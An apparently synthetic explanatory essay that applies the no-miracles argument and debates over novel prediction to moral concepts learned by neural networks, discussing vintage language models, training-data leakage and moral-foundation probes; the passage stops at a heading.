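# What would count as novel predictive success for a learned moral concept

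## Why does the no-miracles argument ask for novel predictions?

According to the no-miracles argument in the philosophy of science, a successful scientific theory is probably at least approximately true, because its success would otherwise be a miracle. Philosophers who accept this conclusion, called scientific realists, think the best theories are roughly right even about things nobody can see, such as electrons. Anti-realists think a theory can predict well without being true, and that its good predictions give us no reason to believe anything more than that it predicts well.

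Philosophers have recently begun to ask whether the no-miracles argument also applies to neural networks, computer programs that learn from examples. One case is a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. A stranger case is a network that has learned from people's judgments to separate wrong acts from permissible ones. If its concept of wrongness also predicted things it had not learned from those judgments, would that be a reason to think the concept captures something true about morality itself? The answer depends largely on what counts as a prediction, which philosophers were debating long before there were neural networks to test.

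### From success to truth

J. J. C. Smart put forward the idea in the 1960s, and Hilary Putnam gave it its familiar wording in 1975: on any view but realism, he thought, the success of science is a miracle. Alai, in *Bayesian "No Miracle Argument" and the Priors of Truth*, sets out a rough version:

1. Miracles aside, only the truth of a theory explains its success.
2. Theory T is successful.
3. So, miracles aside, T is true.

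Alai does not accept the first premise in this form. A theory can fit already known facts because the people who built it were skilled and patient, whether or not it is true. Barnes gives examples in *The Paradox of Predictivism*. Planets sometimes appear to stop and drift backwards across the sky. Ptolemy, who put the earth at the centre, reproduced this by having each planet move on a small circle that travelled round a large one, with speeds chosen to match the observed drift. Defenders of phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off, had to account for things that gain weight when they burn, and some proposed that phlogiston had negative weight.

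Accommodation means fitting a theory to data that its builder used. A novel prediction is a correct consequence that played no part in building the theory, though philosophers disagree about what that requires. The prediction must also be improbable, because a false theory can be right by luck. For example, a false theory that implies an even number on the next spin of a roulette wheel will be right about half the time. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory and the irregular motion of Uranus to calculate the position of an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune within one degree of it. Alai puts the chance of doing this by luck at 1/180 for each of two coordinates, or about 0.00003 for both.

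Critics object that even a very improbable success does not settle how probable the theory is. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives for a hypothesis H and a novel prediction N:

P(H | N) = P(N | H) P(H) / [P(N | H) P(H) + P(N | not-H) P(not-H)]

The answer depends on P(H), the prior probability of H, which the three-line argument omits. Alai replies that if only 2 in 100 of the hypotheses that scientists seriously test are true, the discovery of Neptune raises the probability of H from 0.02 to 0.9985. If only 1 in 10,000 is true, the result is still 0.77. These figures depend heavily on the 0.00003 chance that the prediction would succeed if H were false, which looks too small. The known planets all move close to one plane, and Le Verrier assumed that the new one would too, so one of the two coordinates was unsurprising. If the chance is 1/180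 instead, the first prior gives 0.79 and the second only 0.018. A novel success can therefore be strong or weak evidence, depending on how often hypotheses of that sort turn out true, and nobody knows that rate for moral concepts.

A successful prediction also supports only the parts of a theory needed to make it. Alai imagines a theory on which Zeus makes it rain whenever the barometer is low. Its forecasts are correct, but they depend only on the link between the barometer and the rain. The same caution applies to a network, which holds many learned patterns at once.

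### Mendeleev's missing elements

The favourite example of novel prediction comes from chemistry. In 1869 Dmitri Mendeleev published a table of the known elements in order of atomic weight, in which similar chemical properties recurred at regular intervals. He put question marks where the pattern required an element that no chemist knew, including three with estimated weights of 45, 68 and 70, and in 1871 he described these three in more detail. Chemists found gallium (weight about 69) in 1875, scandium (about 45) in 1879 and germanium (about 72) in 1886. According to STEM Learning (2016), gallium's discoverer, Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran, measured its density as 4.9 grams per cubic centimetre. Mendeleev expected 6.0 and got him to check, and the corrected figure was 5.9.

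The philosophers Patrick Maher and Peter Lipton thought that chemists' confidence in the periodic table came almost entirely from such successes, rather than from its fit with the 62 elements already known. On their account, Mendeleev's colleagues were at best mildly impressed until his first predictions came true, and then the Royal Society gave him its Davy Medal in 1882. Maher argues that the prediction of germanium was supported by 62 elements at first and by 64 after the discovery of scandium. Two more elements could not explain a great jump in confidence, so he concludes that the jump must have come from Mendeleev's having predicted them.

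Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, looked at the historical record and found little sign of a jump. The Society gave the medal jointly to Mendeleev and Lothar Meyer, whose table was essentially the same and who had predicted no new elements. The citation praises the regularity among known elements and never mentions the new ones. Of nine later predictions by Mendeleev on one historian's list, four failed, including an element lighter than hydrogen, for which he calculated an atomic weight of 0.17. He thought this element made up the ether, the medium through which physicists then believed light travelled. Scerri and Worrall think that the table's success in fitting in argon, a gas Mendeleev had not foreseen, counted at least as much as any prediction.

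The historian Stephen Brush read through the chemistry journals and textbooks of the period and reached an intermediate conclusion. Mentions of the periodic law rose sharply after the discovery of gallium, and many chemists gave the law more credit for predicting a new element than for accommodating a known one, but "not thirty-one times as much". Akeroyd (2010), in *The philosophical significance of Mendeleev's successful predictions*, adds that de Boisbaudran and the chemist Per Teodor Cleve had expected gallium and scandium from an older scheme of triads, so the two discoveries also supported that scheme. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, think it is still unclear what persuaded chemists. Maher and Lipton's only evidence for a change of mind was the medal, which does not support their claim. Brush's survey does support giving some extra credit for prediction, but less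 than they proposed.

### Does it matter when the facts came in?

De Boisbaudran found gallium with a spectroscope, without knowing that Mendeleev had predicted it from his periodic table. He could just as easily have found it in 1868, before the table existed. Scerri and Worrall find it bizarre to suppose that gallium would in that case have supported the table significantly less.

The main objection to giving predictions special weight is that whether a fact agrees with a theory doesn't depend on when the fact was measured or on the theorist's private history. Barnes calls the opposite view biographicalism, and thinks it is the main reason many philosophers reject a premium on prediction. John Maynard Keynes suggested in 1921 that predictions seem to carry more weight because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other ground for it, which makes the hypothesis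 stronger. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, even argues that accommodation has an advantage, since data that came before the theory are less likely to have been manipulated in its favour. Gallium's second density measurement could arouse such a suspicion, although Scerri and Worrall think it extremely unlikely that de Boisbaudran shaded his figures.

The usual reply drops the requirement that the fact be discovered after the theory. Astronomers had known about the backward drift of the planets for many centuries when Copernicus put the sun at the centre, yet the drift strongly supports his theory. People on a moving earth will see another planet appear to reverse whenever one of the two overtakes the other, so Copernicus did not have to adjust anything to produce the drift. Ptolemy had to use the drift itself to set the speeds of his circles. On this view, a fact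 of any age counts in full if it is use-novel, meaning that it played no part in constructing the theory.

Whether a theorist used a fact to build a theory is also a matter of history, and it isn't obvious why that history should matter once we have the theory. Many philosophers answer that it is a clue to something else that is hard to see directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) calls this position weak predictivism. In Maher's thought experiment, one person watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the results and adds that the hundredth toss will be heads. Another predicts all hundred in advance and gets the first 99 right. Both end up with the same list, supported by the same 99 results, but only the second has given anyone a reason to trust the prediction for the last toss, because a guesser would get the first 99 right once in 2<sup>99</sup>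 attempts.

### Overfitting

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that successful novel prediction may be a clue that a theory has not overfitted its data. Measurements contain errors, and a theory overfits when it follows the data so closely that it follows the errors as well.

In an invented example, the true law is y = 2x and each measurement is off by about half a unit. An investigator tries to fit four measurements with a straight line and with a cubic. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, and no straight line passes through all four points. A cubic has four, so one cubic passes through every point exactly.

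| x | True value | Measured | Best straight line | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 10 | not yet | 9.6 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 12 | not yet | 11.4 | −10.0 |

The cubic fits the four known points better than the line does, but it predicts the next two very badly. A formula that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973 estimates how well each kind of curve will predict. It takes the logarithm of the probability that the best curve of that kind gives to the data, then subtracts the number of adjustable numbers in the curve. With normally distributed errors of typical size 0.5, and leaving out a constant that both curves share, the line scores −1.3 − 2 = −3.3 and the cubic scores 0 − 4 = −4. A higher score is better, so the formula ranks the line above the cubic before anyone has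 looked at x = 5.

Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny builds her theory on part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers on all of it. If anyone can inspect both theories and work out their scores, Penny's successful predictions add no further evidence. If the theories or the methods are hidden, her success is a sign that she did not overfit, and there is no such sign for Annie. Accommodation, or building a hypothesis to fit the data, is harmless when there is little risk of overfitting. For example, someone who measures a desk at 150 centimetres can safely conclude that it is about 150 centimetres wide.

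Douglas and Magnus think that this account covers only the step from raw data to the regularity behind them, not the further step to a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Hitchcock and Sober think it applies more widely, because a theory's basic assumptions about what exists can play the part of adjustable parameters. Even the narrower reading covers much of the neural network case, since training is curve-fitting on an enormous scale. Akaike's formula is less helpful there. A large network can have billions of parameters, and *What is overfitting* (2021) shows that a model can fit noisy data exactly and still do well on new data. Counting parameters therefore does not reveal whether a network has overfitted, and nobody can read a network's workings from its formula as they can with a cubic. Penny's kind of evidence, success on facts that the builder did not use,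 matters more when the theory is this hard to inspect.

### Moral concepts inside a network

A network turns each input, such as a sentence describing an act, into long lists of numbers called its internal activity, and training shapes how it does this. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that the resulting patterns may implicitly encode real structure that nobody supplied, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the patterns mean.

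A learned moral concept is a pattern inside a neural network that separates, for example, wrong acts from permissible ones and influences the network's output. A moral feature is the measurable form of that pattern, usually a direction in the network's internal activity, which means a weighted sum of the activity values that is higher for wrong acts than for permissible ones. Researchers look for such features with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the internal activity to find out what information it carries. The definition of a concept includes influence on the output because a probe can succeed by detecting information that the network never uses.

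Whether a learned moral concept could be true to anything depends on what morality is. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. Error theorists agree that moral claims are meant to describe such independent facts, but hold that there are none and that all the claims are therefore false. Expressivists hold that someone who calls an act wrong is mainly expressing an attitude, not describing a fact. Relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to the standards of a culture or a person. Constructivists hold that moral truths exist but depend on what people would accept under suitable conditions.

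*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two parts of the no-miracles argument's conclusion, that the best theories are approximately true and that the things they posit are real. Applied to morality, the second part would mean that there is a property of wrongness, beyond people's opinions about it, that the concept could respond to.

### From theories to AlphaFold2

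The philosophers Darrell Rowbottom, William Peden and André Curtis-Trudel argue that the no-miracles argument extends to successful AI systems. Their main case is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In the field's standard competition in 2020, its median error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, which is less than the width of a typical atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the runner-up.

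Rowbottom and his colleagues deal with three obstacles. First, a network contains no sentences, so it seems to contain nothing that could be true. They replace approximate truth with accuracy, which a map can have even though it is not a sentence. Second, some philosophers hold that nothing represents anything unless a person intends it to. Rowbottom and his colleagues answer that on the leading naturalistic theories of mind, parts of a brain represent the world because of their causes, structure or function, and parts of a network can do so in the same way. Third, nobody can point to a theory inside AlphaFold2. But Le Verrier needed observations, idealised models and approximations as well as Newton's law to predict Neptune, and the credit for the success goes to all of these together.

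To avoid the base-rate objection they follow Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann and argue about a whole field instead of a single theory. Suppose that an accurate theory succeeds 90% of the time, an inaccurate one 10% of the time, and that 30% of the theories in the field succeed. Out of 1,000 theories, 250 must then be accurate, because 225 of those and 75 of the other 750 make up the 300 successes. So a successful theory has a 75% chance of being accurate. The version for AI puts systems in place of theories:

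1. An accurate system is likely to succeed.
2. An inaccurate system is unlikely to succeed.
3. So, given a suitable rate of success in the field, a successful system is probably accurate.

Rowbottom and his colleagues claim that this argument is as good as the original, so someone who accepts the original should accept this one too. They do not claim that it is sound. An anti-realist could agree that the two are equally good and treat the AI version as a reason to distrust both.

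Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, doubt that networks make many novel predictions. They trained a network to detect cancer in images of lymph nodes from one Dutch hospital, and scored it on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.98 on new slides from the same hospital and 0.94 on slides from a second hospital, which prepared and stained its tissue differently. Pizzochero and Ratti argue that most successful outputs of this kind, which engineers would call predictions, have a strong element of accommodation, because training selected the network for patterns that the new images share with the old ones. Alai's version of the no-miracles argument supports a similar conclusion, since it excludes predictions of things similar to those used in building the theory. AlphaFold2 learned from a large database of solved structures, so its successes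 may be less like the discovery of Neptune than its accuracy suggests.

### What nobody can measure

Even so, a biologist who doubts one of AlphaFold2's structures can determine the structure by experiment, and the competition scored its entries against structures found that way. The lymph-node labels were also human judgments, but laboratory tests on the tissue can check a pathologist's judgment. The labels behind a moral feature are human opinions about which acts are wrong. If the feature classifies a new act differently than people do, a researcher can ask more people, or ask the same people to think harder, but this will produce more opinions rather than a second measurement like the one that settled the density of gallium.

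This weakens the second premise of the AI argument. A network that badly misrepresented the shapes of proteins would soon fail against experiment, but one that badly misrepresented morality could keep succeeding as long as the people who wrote the labels and the people who checked the answers shared its mistake. Without further premises, the argument supports only the conclusion that the network accurately represents moral opinion. An error theorist or an expressivist can accept that. A constructivist might find it more interesting if the opinions were close to those that people would hold under suitable conditions.

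The realist can reply that moral opinions might be rough readings of moral facts, much as thermometer readings are of temperature. Someone who had only the thermometer readings could still learn about temperature. But physicists can check a thermometer against boiling water, and realists and their opponents disagree about whether ethics has any comparable check. Correctly predicting more opinions would not settle that disagreement, since a good model of opinion would make the same predictions.

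## When is a prediction new to a model trained on human text?

A large language model is a network trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Much of that text is about how people ought to behave, including many arguments about slavery, theft, war and the treatment of animals. To decide whether a moral concept found inside the network has predicted anything, we need to know what would still be new after training on that text.

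Philosophers of science have used three tests of whether a fact is new to a theory. A fact has temporal novelty if it became known after the theory. It has use-novelty if it played no part in building the theory. It has what we can call kind-novelty if it differs in kind from the facts used to build the theory. A fact can easily pass one test and fail another, especially when the "theory" is a network trained on text.

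### Later facts and unused facts

Karl Popper favoured temporal novelty. For a network, a result is temporally novel if it comes after the latest text in the training data, which is easy to check. An opinion poll from 2030 is temporally novel for any model whose training text ends in 2026. But that text may already contain someone's guess at the answer. If a columnist wrote in 2026 that most people would condemn some practice by 2030, a model that makes the same forecast may only be repeating the columnist's.

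Elie Zahar proposed in 1973 that a fact is novel if it did not belong to the problem that the theory was meant to solve. His example was the orbit of Mercury, which drifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known this for decades, but Zahar argued that Einstein had not used it to construct general relativity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Michael Gardner with noticing that this example does not fit Zahar's definition, since a fact can be part of the problem a theorist has in mind without being used to construct the theory. Engineers train a language model to predict the next word, and no moral question is part of that problem. By Zahar's definition, every moral verdict the model gives would therefore be novel, including those that appear many times in its training text. Use-novelty is a more sensible test because it excludes verdicts that were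 used to train the model.

John Worrall explains use-novelty with the wave theory of light, which does not by itself specify the wavelength of any particular light. A physicist can shine a sodium lamp through two slits, measure the bright and dark fringes and calculate the wavelength from them. The completed theory fits the fringes because the physicist used them to complete it, so they support it only if there is some other reason to think that light is a wave. If the same wavelength then gives the right pattern for a single slit, that result counts fully as evidence for the theory. Worrall also gives full credit to results that follow from a theory's central idea with nothing to adjust, as the backward drift of the planets follows from Copernicus's. A network starts with random parameters, so it has no central idea about morality. Training data then set the parameters that produce all its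 moral verdicts, so it can have a novel success only with a verdict that those data did not supply.

The objection that a theorist's private history should not matter is weaker for networks, because a training program has no intentions and what it used is a matter of which documents went into it. In practice this is hard to find out, since companies rarely publish a full list of the documents, which can run to trillions of words, and nobody can inspect a parameter and tell which sentences gave it its value.

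Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, rejects the search for novelty because of that objection, and instead asks what the theory itself implies, how specifically, and over how wide a range. This works for a theory in equations, where a reader can see whether a result follows from the main idea or had to be put in by hand. It is harder to apply to a network, because the output looks the same whether the network has stored an opinion or worked it out. Douglas and Magnus make a similar point about any theory whose structure is not transparent. Nobody can tell what such a theory needed, so they suggest relying on temporal novelty, because a theorist cannot fit a theory to a result that nobody has yet.

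### More of the same

A prediction can be unimpressive even if the fact it predicts came after the theory and was not used to build it. Someone who measures a desk today can predict that it will be the same width tomorrow. Douglas and Magnus find this prediction unimpressive because the phenomenon is so familiar. Ordinary induction, the expectation that new cases will resemble old ones, is enough to explain its success. Anti-realists can use induction too, so such a success gives no reason to believe in anything deeper than the pattern itself.

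Alai (2013), in *Novel Predictions and the No Miracle Argument*, therefore adds to use-novelty the requirements that the fact be improbable beforehand and that it differ in kind from the facts the theory was based on. Both requirements come in degrees, so novelty does too.

Douglas and Magnus describe a network, discussed by the philosopher Paul Churchland, that learned to tell rocks from mines by their sonar echoes. If such a network does well on new echoes, it has found a general pattern rather than just overfitting the old ones. But the new echoes still come from rocks and mines, and induction leads us to expect the pattern to continue. The same is true of a moral feature that is fitted to a thousand stories about theft and broken promises and gets the next hundred right.

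There is no agreed way to measure how different two moral cases are. Stealing a bicycle and illegally copying a film look different to a reader, but a network may respond to both as taking something without paying. It helps to use Alan Musgrave's rule that a prediction is novel if the best rival theory does not also make it. Ordinary induction can serve as the rival. For each test case, a program could find the most similar cases in the training text and copy their verdicts. If this crude method does as well as the moral feature, the feature's success needs no deeper explanation.

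The improbability condition is also harder to meet than it looks. A guesser has about one chance in a million of getting twenty yes-or-no verdicts all right, but only if the verdicts are independent. If most of the cases involve cruelty, a network that has learned only that cruelty is wrong will get most of them right.

### A model from 1850

Suppose someone trains a language model on surviving English text up to the end of 1850 and asks it whether slavery is wrong, and it answers yes. Slavery was then legal in 15 of the 31 American states, and the Thirteenth Amendment did not abolish it until 1865. Judged by dates alone, the model anticipated a major moral change.

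But the training text would include William Lloyd Garrison's newspaper *The Liberator*, first published in 1831, Frederick Douglass's 1845 account of his life as a slave, and the debates that led the British Parliament to end slavery in most of its empire in 1833. The model's condemnation of slavery may only repeat what it read in sources like these.

The text also includes defences of slavery. In 1837 John C. Calhoun told the United States Senate that slavery was "a positive good", and the same view appeared in many sermons and newspapers. We might count the model's choice between the two sides as the prediction, though there are more mundane explanations for it. Abolitionists may have asked "Is slavery wrong?" in those words more often than slaveholders did, so that the wording makes their answer more likely. The libraries whose books were later scanned may also have kept more from one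 side. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth similarly warn in *History LLMs* that models of this kind reflect which records survived and were digitised.

A forecast that most Americans would come to condemn slavery would be more novel than the condemnation itself, because in 1850 no one could yet report the outcome. But abolitionists had made the same forecast, and supporters of many failed causes had made equally confident ones.

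Some opinions from the period would be missing from the training text. Around 1785 Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay against punishing sex between men, but nobody published it in full until 1978. If the model gave Bentham's verdict and that verdict appeared nowhere else in its training text, the verdict would be use-novel even though it was 65 years old.

A model trained on today's web has probably already seen arguments for whatever minority opinion becomes orthodox by 2050. Researchers can check for verbatim copying. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, gave four modern models passages from 16 little-known old books, each with a name missing, and the models never supplied the right name in 240 attempts. This is good evidence that they had not stored those books word for word, but the test would not detect an argument that a model had picked up from hundreds of paraphrases.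 Underwood and colleagues also point out that the past is finite, and that it is too late to make a test from it that could be kept securely out of future training data.

### Language models that stop at a date

Telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1850 does not help. Göttlich and colleagues write that language models "cannot forget" and that no prompt can fully remove their hindsight. The cleanest remedy is a vintage language model, trained only on text written before a chosen date. Three of the larger ones are talkie (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*), TypewriterLM (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026, *A Language Model from 1913*) and Ranke-4B, which Göttlich and colleagues trained in Zurich. daily.dev lists five versions of Ranke-4B.

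| Model | Training text ends in | Parameters | Training text (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion |
| Ranke-4B | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion |

Levine and colleagues collected books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases, and stopped at the end of 1930 because American copyright has expired on works up to that date. All of it had to be transcribed from paper. In their experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Newer AI systems transcribe better but sometimes insert modern facts into the old text, and the cutoff is meant to keep those facts out.

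These projects also allow comparisons between models. Levine and colleagues trained a twin of talkie, identical in design, on modern web text. If the twin's outputs condemn a practice and talkie's do not, the difference must come from the training text. Comparing the versions of Ranke-4B could show whether a moral verdict appears only once the training text is recent enough to contain it.

To test whether later events were new to talkie, Levine and colleagues measured how improbable nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from the *New York Times* were to the model. Events after 1930 were more surprising, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s. Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on TypewriterLM with 2,344 events from Wikipedia. The average surprise score was about 1.24 for events up to 1913 and 1.60 for later ones. So most of the later history was new to both models, although a few later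 documents could have been in the training data without noticeably changing the averages.

### What gets past the filters

Leakage occurs when information about the test answers reaches a model before the test. Levine and colleagues filtered talkie's training text for anachronisms, but when they asked it who was president in 1936, its answer included Franklin D. Roosevelt and several of his New Deal laws. The model also had some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

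One leak in TypewriterLM concerned a moral change. The first version, whose training text was supposed to end at 1913, generated an explanation that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had abolished segregation in the United States. Luo and colleagues traced this output to the journal of the House of Representatives. Their filter used the catalogue date, which for a long-running series can be the year it began, in this case 1789, so it let through volumes from the late twentieth century.

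Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, found similar problems in about 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918. One library classified works by literary period, not by translation date, so the corpus included 11 volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s. Kocur estimates that between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus is later text from that library. Old text can also be mistaken for later text. A scanned encyclopedia seemed to mention 1989, but the printed date was 1289.

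Luo and colleagues tested for leaked facts by asking models about events and requiring the right year plus a correct detail that was not in the question. The best version of TypewriterLM passed for only 0.1% of events after its cutoff, but it also passed for only 6.2% of events before the cutoff. A model that can recall so little of what it was trained on could contain many leaks that the test would miss. Leaked values are even harder to find. A model trained on text up to 1913 should not be able to describe the Civil Rights Act, but if it disapproves of segregation, it may have learned this from a 1960s book that slipped into its training data or from a reformer writing in 1910. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not capture leaks of this kind.

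Modern values can also enter after the main training, when developers teach a model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie for this on old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks. They then trained it to give answers that a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated more highly, and finally trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic, and a smaller version started speaking in bulleted lists after the training. If the chat version of talkie shares a moral opinion with Claude, we can't tell whether it learned that opinion from text available in 1930 or from Claude in 2026.

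Luo and colleagues were stricter. In their conversational training, the answers could contain only words from a passage of the period, plus a few others such as "the". But they still used a language model to filter these answers for quality, and its biases may have affected which ones were kept. The base versions of talkie and TypewriterLM are safer for research on moral concepts because they have had no conversational training.

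Vintage models are also weak, so a failed prediction may only show a lack of ability. Underwood and colleagues found that these models cannot compete with commercial models at writing answers in the style of a period. They do better when researchers measure which of several given answers the models rate most probable. On fill-in-the-blank questions about the years 1831 to 1930, talkie's base version favoured the right answer 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for its web-trained counterpart. Moral tests of vintage models should probably also compare the probabilities of given answers, rather than rely on written ones.

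Worrall asks whether a theory needed a fact, regardless of what its author did with it. The equivalent test for a network is to remove every document about slavery from the training text, retrain, and see whether the new model still condemns slavery when someone describes it. Researchers can afford to do this with a small model. Kocur trained three models, the largest with 349 million parameters, for about $104. Finding every relevant document would be harder than paying for the training. Even after Kocur removed duplicates, 180 of 2,944 documents sampled for testing shared at least half their content with the training text.

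### The network's answer and the feature's

Either a network's answer or the reading of a moral feature inside it can be new when the other is not. Both depend on the text that trained the network, but the reading also depends on the labelled examples that researchers used to fit a probe.

Suppose researchers fit a probe to labelled stories about lying and theft, and the resulting feature gives slavery a high score for wrongness. This result is new relative to the probe's examples, which did not include slavery. But if the network was trained on Douglass and Garrison, it may already have grouped slavery with theft, as many abolitionists did by calling slaveholders man-stealers. In that case, the high score would reflect an abolitionist argument from the network's training text.

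The reverse can happen with a vintage model. The network's training text may end in 1850, while the labels used to train the probe come from people living now. If those people label beating a servant or a wife as wrong, the probe may learn some combination of the network's activity that reproduces this modern verdict. Filtering the old text will not fix this, because the verdict came from the labels. A prediction is new to the feature only if it was missing from both the text and the labels.

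The network may also give the right answer without using the feature, for instance by recalling a sentence, in which case the answer does not count as a predictive success for the feature. To check whether the network used the feature, researchers can alter the activity along the feature's direction and see whether the answer changes.

### Choosing what works

Researchers can also accommodate the data themselves, by choosing a hypothesis after seeing the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study that compared many childhood experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. It found several strong correlations, but with so many comparisons some were likely to appear by chance. The philosopher Deborah Mayo concludes that a hypothesis picked out of the results in this way has not passed a serious test.

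Anyone looking for a moral feature has many options. A network processes its input in a series of steps called layers, and a probe can be fitted to any of them. With 40 layers and five sets of labels, there are 200 possible features. Suppose none of them is related to the answers in a test of 20 yes-or-no cases. Each still has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right, so on average about four of the 200 will do so by luck. A researcher who reports only the best one will appear to have found a predictive feature.

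Douglas and Magnus imagine a scientist who secretly collects data, adjusts her theory to fit them, and then presents them as a prediction. Most people would call this dishonest. A researcher who tries every layer on the test cases before choosing one has done much the same, perhaps without realising it.

Hindsight can also affect the choice of questions. Anyone who tests a model trained on text up to 1913 knows which reforms succeeded. Votes for women is an obvious topic to include, but many reformers of the time also supported eugenics and the prohibition of alcohol. If the test left those two out, a model that simply favoured whatever reformers wanted would seem better at prediction than it is.

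Barnes distinguishes honest cases from the rest by the evidence a scientist relied on in endorsing a theory, not by how the scientist arrived at it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains. A researcher may therefore find a feature by any method, including luck, but must fix the layer, the probe and the labels, and commit to the result, before seeing how it performs on the test cases.

A more sweeping objection is that the background knowledge people need to design and interpret a machine learning system strictly limits how new its findings can be. In *Strong Novelty Regained*, Champion considers the standards behind this objection too restrictive. The objection seems only partly right in the moral case. Researchers who label examples as morally wrong supply the concept for those examples, but their labels do not determine how the feature will respond to a case unlike any of them.

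### A scale of novelty

Novelty comes in degrees, so the examples below are arranged on a scale. The scale follows Alai's idea that a prediction counts for more when it differs more in kind from the data behind it. The examples are for the model from 1850.

| Grade | What the feature gets right | Example | Simplest explanation of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Repetition | A verdict found in the text or labels | Slavery is wrong | Copying |
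| 1. More of the same | A new case of a familiar kind | A new story about a stolen horse | Ordinary induction |
| 2. Unfamiliar case | A case that differs in kind from those in the training data | Secretly recording a stranger's voice | Moral reasoning picked up from the text |
| 3. Later moral change | Which opinions people will come to hold | Most Americans will condemn slavery by 1900 | A good model of how opinions change |
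| 4. Fact beyond opinion | Something that is not anyone's moral opinion | Which of two customs shortens lives, in records compiled after 1850 | Opinions that already reflected the fact |

Researchers usually call a grade 2 case out-of-distribution. Temporal novelty has no grade of its own because it mainly serves to make leakage unlikely. Within a grade, a prediction counts for more the less probable it was beforehand.

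A result keeps its grade only if the answer was missing from the training text and the labels, and if the researchers chose the feature without seeing how it performed on the test. Otherwise it drops to grade 0, whatever its subject. A forecast that slavery would be condemned is therefore grade 3 if the model worked it out, but grade 0 if the model got it from *The Liberator*. Often nobody will be able to tell which happened. Douglas and Magnus suggest that in such cases we can presume accommodation and give the result whatever weight an accommodated fact deserves.

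## Does getting unfamiliar moral cases right count?

Unfamiliar cases are grade 2 on the scale of novelty. They are much easier to test than forecasts of moral change, because nobody has to wait to see whether the change happens. In 2026 several research groups looked for moral features inside networks or tested networks' moral judgments on new material, so there is now a fair amount of evidence.

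### Moral directions inside networks

Much of this work borrows moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others developed. According to the theory, people's moral judgments draw on several separate concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, fitted one probe for each of the six concerns, or foundations, in three small open models. Each probe learned to distinguish 32 sentences about one foundation, such as loyalty, from 32 neutral sentences of similar length, structure and topic. All six probes were nearly perfect on the 16 sentences held back for testing. The average cosine between the six moral probes' directions was 0.26, where 1 means two directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. Six non-moral probes, for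 sentiment, style, grammaticality, tense, singular or plural, and topic, averaged only 0.013. So the moral directions are distinct but have something in common. The network learned what they have in common from its training text, since the average cosine was 0.06 before training and 0.34 after 5,000 training steps.

The moral probes may share something other than morality. Moral sentences are often emotionally charged, and Reblitz-Richardson did not run the obvious check, which is to train probes on emotional but non-moral subjects. The comparison also seems to favor finding a shared moral component, because care and fairness belong to one subject, while tense and topic have little to do with each other. Probes for six kinds of illness might share a component too. The moral probes also separate moral sentences from neutral ones, not wrong acts from permissible ones. A high score means roughly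 that a sentence is about a moral matter, which could be equally true of a kept promise and a broken one.

Reblitz-Richardson also used 300 short dilemmas that each set two foundations against each other. In one, a nurse breaks protocol to give a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. A probe fitted to dilemmas of care against authority has a direction that lies partly in the plane formed by the separate directions for care and authority. On average, about 12% of a dilemma direction lay in the plane for its own two foundations, compared with 4% for planes formed by foundations that the dilemma does not involve. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that most of the other 88% represents the conflict itself, but much of it may be prose style, because the dilemmas are short narratives and the original sentences are plain statements. Reblitz-Richardson found that this difference in style explained why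 the two groups of directions looked so far apart.

The dilemmas also test the six directions on unfamiliar material. The directions came from plain statements, yet for every foundation they scored the moral text above its neutral partner in more than 95% of the dilemma pairs. However, the scores had shifted relative to the old cut-off between moral and neutral, so using that cut-off gave an accuracy of only 61.3% in one model and 54.0% in a larger one of the same family.

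### Pushing the answers around

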